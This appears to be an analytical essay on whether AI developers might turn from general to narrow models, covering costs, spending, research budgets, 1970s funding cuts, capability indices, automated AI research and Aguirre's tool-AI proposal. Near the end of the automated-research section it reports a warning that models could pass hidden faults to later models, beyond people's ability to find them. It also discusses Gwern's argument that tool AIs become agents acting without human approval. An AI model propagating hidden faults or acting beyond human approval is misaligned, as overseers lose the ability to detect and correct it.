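Composer 2 is also a general model that Cursor trained further. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so it avoided paying for most of the broad pretraining.

Decision models are also built on general ones. Slashdot's *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models* (2026) quotes a report in The Register that Cloudflare built Clef on Alibaba's general Qwen models. Microsoft used a Qwen model too, although it is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Even the hospital's model was trained on about eight times as much web text as clinical text.

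A firm can also distil a narrow model from a general one. At the insurer's price of 1 cent per task, a general model could label 100,000 letters for $1,000, and the insurer could train a small model on the results. Building a narrow model this way can cost thousands of dollars instead of hundreds of thousands, so many more firms can reach the break-even point. Several developers' terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so the firm has to check what its contract allows.

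A specialised label can also hide how general a product still is. Cloudflare describes GLM-5.3 as a coding model, and its developer, Z.ai, got all of the model's improvement over the previous version from post-training. Yet Cloudflare used it to write letters to customers about damaged goods.

GPT-Rosalind, the life-sciences model that OpenAI released to approved organisations, seems to be another case. It can review papers, propose explanations and help plan experiments. These tasks require broad knowledge and reasoning, so GPT-Rosalind is almost certainly a general GPT model with extra training. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome is much narrower: it predicts what a change in DNA will do, but can't discuss a paper on the subject. OpenAI can sell GPT-Rosalind to drug companies without giving up its general research, because the same research produces both GPT-Rosalind and OpenAI's general models.

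The large developers have also begun to sell narrow services directly. According to Clubic, OpenAI offers one for making decisions, which accepts text and images. A customer that switches to a narrow product may therefore still be paying a developer of general models.

### What buyers pay for

Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025. About $8.4 billion went to general assistants and similar products, and $3.5 billion to applications for particular industries, many of which run on general models. Revenue from general models has since grown so much that by October 2026, Anthropic's run rate alone was more than twice that $37 billion.

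These figures leave out much of the older narrow AI, which companies mostly use themselves rather than sell. Meta, for example, uses specialised systems to choose which advertisements people see.

Spending also understates how many tasks buyers give to narrow models, because those models are cheap. Suppose a firm moves half its tasks from a general model to a narrow one that costs a two-hundredth as much per task. The narrow model then does half the tasks but accounts for only about 0.5 per cent of the spending. Buyers prefer general models for the work they spend most on, but we can't tell from their spending which kind they use more often.

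That low price makes it hard for a developer to earn much from a narrow model. Eight days after launching Clef, Cloudflare announced a cheaper version of its smaller model in *Introducing Clef-omni with full multimodality* (2026), cutting the price from 9 cents to 3.8 cents per million tokens, just below Jev's. At that price, Cloudflare would have to process about 26 quadrillion tokens to earn $1 billion. Anthropic earned nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company with large compute commitments can sell narrow models too, but it would struggle to pay its bills with the revenue.

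## What would happen to general capability if companies turned to narrow systems?

Even a developer with large compute contracts might turn to narrow systems if investors lost patience, if customers decided cheaper models were good enough, or if a new law made general systems too risky to sell. The effect on general capability would depend on where the money, compute and researchers went.

General research would lose engineers and chips. But narrow products might earn enough to pay for more general research than before, much as advertising pays for it at Google. Some, such as coding tools, would also speed up their makers' own research, though others, such as weather models, would not.

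General capability could also grow without any single model improving, if somebody connected enough narrow systems. Or other organisations could take over developing general-purpose systems, perhaps by hiring the researchers the large developers no longer wanted.

### A research budget before and after

Suppose a developer has revenue R, raises outside capital K in the same year, and spends a share g of the total on general research. Its budget for general research is

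g × (R + K)

The amounts in the table are invented.

| Case | Revenue | Outside capital | Share for general research | Spent on general research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the turn | 60 | 40 | 50% | 50 |
| narrow products sell well | 100 | 40 | 40% | 56 |
| they sell well, but investors leave | 100 | 0 | 40% | 40 |
| sales don't grow, and investors leave | 60 | 0 | 30% | 18 |

In the second case, general research gets more money even though its share falls. Its share could drop to about 36 per cent before its budget fell below the original 50. In the last case, general research loses nearly two thirds of its money.

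Revenue and outside capital can also affect each other. Investors who valued Anthropic at over $1 trillion were presumably hoping for more than narrow products such as document-sorting software, so a developer that gave up general AI might lose its outside capital.

A budget is also only a rough guide to progress. If several developers left general research at once, demand for chips would fall, and the remaining developers could buy more compute per dollar. At half the price, a budget of 18 would buy as much compute as 36 did before. Better tools could also let each researcher do more. To match its old output on a budget of 18, the developer would need to get about 2.8 times as much research from each dollar.

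### Could narrow parts add up to a general system?

Drexler's collection of services would be general even if each service did only one job, but reliability is one difficulty. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. If a job needed 20 steps at that rate, and any failure spoiled the result, it would succeed only 44 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that would rise to 82 per cent.

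Something also has to divide an unfamiliar job into steps and detect when one goes wrong. In November 2026, Meta released Muse Ember, a cheap model for an agent's repetitive tasks, but a bigger model does the planning. Combining models this way makes general AI cheaper to use but still requires a general model. Narrow systems could replace the general model only if planning also became routine, or if customers stopped asking for anything new.

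### The cuts of the 1970s

Funders have turned away from general AI before. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of automating particular tasks and of using computers to study the brain. But he thought the work meant to connect the two, much of it on robots and general reasoning, had achieved little.

One of his main reasons was that methods which worked on small problems failed on larger ones. A program that considers ten options at each of three steps has 1,000 combinations to check. With ten steps, it has ten billion. The council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities.

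In 1969, the US Congress required military research to have a direct connection to a military function. The Pentagon's research agency had paid for much of the country's AI research with few conditions, but in the 1970s it increasingly wanted projects with a definite use.

Academics kept working towards general AI, partly because many had permanent posts and didn't need to sell anything. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon continued to study general problem solving at Carnegie Mellon University. Geoffrey Hinton finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, had trouble finding money for neural network research in Britain and moved to California.

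### The boom in expert systems

AI funding returned in the 1980s, mostly for narrow systems such as expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if–then rules taken from specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose the parts for each customer's order, which reportedly saved it about $25 million a year. Many other companies then set up AI departments.

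The market began to collapse in 1987. Ordinary workstations had become as fast as the expensive computers that many expert systems ran on, and companies found it costly to keep the rules up to date.

The boom did support at least one attempt at general AI. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc at a research consortium of American technology companies. He wanted to give computers common sense by writing down millions of everyday facts and rules. Contracts with companies and government agencies later helped keep Cyc going for decades, but it never produced general AI.

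The methods behind today's models came mostly from elsewhere. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on training neural networks, based on their work at two American universities. Customers who wanted narrow products, not general AI, also helped. At Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, Yann LeCun built networks that read handwritten numbers, and banks used them to process cheques. Later, people who bought graphics cards for video games funded the development of the chips that Hinton's group used in 2012.

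This history suggests that general research can survive a long period in which funders prefer narrow systems. Progress may be slow, though, since 39 years passed between Lighthill's report and Hinton's result. The comparison is imperfect because improving an expert system taught researchers little about neural networks, but today's developers make many narrow products from general models, so they have a reason to keep improving the general ones.

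### Did general progress slow after the 2026 turn?

A more recent test came in March 2026, when OpenAI turned to coding and business customers. It dropped some products but kept building general models, so the case tests only the effect of narrower priorities rather than narrow systems.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows how fast the best score rose before and after the turn.

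| Period | Best score at the start | Best score at the end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to March 2026 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 14.9 |
| March to June 2026 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 14.9 |
| March to September 2026 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | about 165 or 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 13 to 15 |

The last score is less exact because it comes from a different edition of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166, but it also gives an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about a point more than Epoch's earlier table did. Epoch has also changed its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so comparing scores from different editions takes some care.

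The index would show a collapse but could miss a modest slowdown. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, and the best score rose by only about four points between March and June.

Later results also show no sign of a slowdown. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 11 weeks earlier. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task.

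Nor does a turn to coding seem to have raised average scores while other abilities stood still. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. OpenAI's models also led a trial version of a robotics test from Artificial Analysis. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in about six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of games at its basic difficulty. Few businesses would pay for that skill, so the gain probably came from broader improvements, unless developers had trained their models on similar games.

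Models perform less impressively in ordinary jobs. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI couldn't yet do its staff's jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two newest models led Epoch's index but also fell short of its standard for employees. Epoch is only one employer, but a rising index score may exaggerate how much more work a model can do.

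None of this shows what OpenAI would have achieved without the turn. The models of 2026 also drew on ideas from earlier years, so if OpenAI has since neglected an important new method, the loss may take years to appear.

Some evidence suggests that training on selected tasks can raise general capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its capabilities index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. That was roughly when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. But developers were also using more compute, so the timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration.

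### Automated AI research as a business plan

Anthropic may have a more direct reason to pursue general capability through a narrow target. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core business plan. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as the last stage in a sequence, when agents could build and train new models themselves, but gives no date for it. In the earlier stages, people wrote all the code, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and then let agents edit whole files. Agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

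"Core business plan" is Mowshowitz's summary. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, and a warning that Anthropic could fall behind without automated research doesn't prove that its managers expect to automate research. But the company's early focus on coding fits his reading.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which mainly assisted human researchers, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't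 caused it.

Epoch's public scores show a similar pattern. Between August 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's best score rose from 144.4 to 162.5, a gain of 18 points, while the best score from any developer rose by 12.5. Part of Anthropic's progress was therefore catching up with its rivals, whether or not AI tools made that possible. Across the field, the public scores show steady progress more than a clear acceleration, although METR also saw models that Anthropic hadn't released.

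Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect. They said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may have overestimated, but a large gain in part of the work can also produce a small gain overall. Suppose AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, perhaps because researchers must still wait for experiments to finish. The project then takes about 0.54 of its original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), so it is about 1.85 times as fast.

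Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the findings harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The findings also appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when evidence of rapid progress was useful to the company. Still, METR reached its own conclusions, and Anthropic couldn't hide that it had removed evidence.

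OpenAI is pursuing automated research too, and aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last, because a year of it would multiply the value of that use by 4,096. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, meeting that threshold meant helping each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would.

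If companies narrowed their work to coding and AI research, general capability would probably keep rising, at least on tasks with clear measures of success. But automated research might create new reasons to slow down. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns investors that models could pass their faults on to later models, where people might struggle to find them.

### If investment in AI fell

A fall in investment could push developers towards whatever earns money soonest. In November 2026, the journalist Moran reported that the rise in AI shares had slowed somewhat as investors worried about capital spending and weaker demand. But Anthropic's record listing that month shows that plenty of money was still available.

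Revenue growth has made the leading developers less dependent on new investors. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. This revenue pays for compute, which leads to better models and more revenue. If sales stopped growing, developers would lose this extra money just as investors became more cautious.

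The developers would enter such a downturn in very different positions.

| Developer | Money it could still use | Main danger for general research |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's profits from advertising and cloud services | Google gives the chips to other divisions |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's advertising profits | Mark Zuckerberg changes his mind |
| Anthropic | sales, and cash for a few years | large fixed payments for compute |
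| OpenAI | sales, but its accounts aren't public | it may need more private funding |
| SpaceXAI | Starlink's profits and rent from its data centres | its main tenant can leave early |
| new research companies | money they have already raised | most have little or no revenue |

Google is probably the safest, because it has a large income from outside AI and owns many of its chips. A small research company could also outlast a larger one if it had raised enough money to cover several years of expenses and kept its staff small, but it would struggle to pay for a very large training run.

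Long compute contracts could help general research for a while. If customers left, a developer would still have to pay for its idle chips, so using them for experiments would cost little extra. In the small model of serving and research, if p starts equal to r and then halves, the best share of compute for research rises from 50 to 80 per cent. But if the developer ran short of cash, it would do better to rent out the chips, as SpaceX has done, or to cut research that wouldn't bring in revenue soon.

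Other organisations might then buy or rent the unused chips cheaply. Something similar happened after telephone companies laid far too many internet cables in the 1990s. Many of those companies failed, and younger internet companies could then use the capacity at low prices. But chips become outdated within several years, while buried cables can last for decades, so newcomers would have less time to benefit.

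Universities could keep working on the ideas, as they did in the 1970s, but they probably couldn't train the largest models. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent slightly more on compute than the US National Science Foundation's entire 2024 budget of about $9 billion. A large government could fund a programme of that size if it thought its security depended on general AI. It wouldn't need customers, but it might keep the results secret and direct much of the work towards military uses.

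### Proposals to favour narrow tools

Some people want governments to push companies towards narrower systems. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, proposed one such plan in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He is mainly concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would allow "tool AI", which has at most two of these at a high level. Examples could include an extremely capable program that only predicts protein structures, or a chatbot that knows about every subject but acts only when someone asks. His plan therefore restricts the combination more than generality itself.

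Aguirre proposes a legal limit of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. The second limit is roughly the full theoretical speed of 100,000 H100 chips. He also wants developers of systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous to be liable for the harm they cause even if they weren't careless, and executives to be personally liable in some cases. Makers of narrower, weaker or more passive systems would face lighter rules.

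Liability would change which systems are profitable. Suppose a fully autonomous general system earns a company $10 billion more than a narrow one, but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so a company that had to pay for all the damage it caused would choose the narrow system. If the company could pay only $500 billion before going bankrupt, its expected cost would be $5 billion, and it would choose the general one. Personal liability would give executives a reason to care about the damage the company couldn't pay for.

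The compute limits might not restrict capability for long. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained at the limit two years from now would be as capable as one trained today with eight times as much compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, against the wishes of companies that had built their products around it.

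Developers could also turn a permitted tool into an agent quite easily. If a chatbot can write good instructions, a short program can carry them out and prompt it for the next step. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would encourage this, because a system that can act is faster than one that waits for a person's approval and can learn more by choosing what to try. The popularity of coding agents supports his prediction. Aguirre can reply that liability is necessary because customers won't prefer the safer tool on their own.

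Specialised systems can also be dangerous. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the web browser Firefox during testing. Knowledge of such flaws is valuable to criminals as well as to the browser's maker. Rules based mainly on generality could miss such a system, although Aguirre also proposes safety requirements for other powerful systems.

A country that adopted these limits alone might also lose its developers or its lead in AI. Aguirre proposes an international agreement. Governments could verify compliance partly by tracking advanced chips, which few companies make. This seems possible in principle, but a government that thought general AI would decide a war would have a strong reason to cheat.

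### How to recognise a real shift

Outsiders would have to judge a real shift by indirect signs, each of which could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where outsiders could see it | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| scores rise in fields that earn money and stall elsewhere | independent tests in many fields | a test has become too easy to show further gains |
| less compute for broad pretraining | estimates and company statements | better methods, or a delay for safety |
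| fewer jobs in pretraining, more with clients | Epoch AI's daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's job adverts | the company hires more client staff but keeps its researchers |
| research spending falls for several years | Anthropic's published accounts | chips become cheaper |
| the company lets large compute contracts lapse | accounts of developers and suppliers | it has bought its own chips |

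The earliest sign of a turn to narrow systems may come from tests of abilities that few customers pay for. If new models kept improving at coding but not at unfamiliar games, for example, their developer might have stopped working on breadth. Job adverts and spending over the following year could help show whether the company had chosen to stop or was still trying to solve a research problem.
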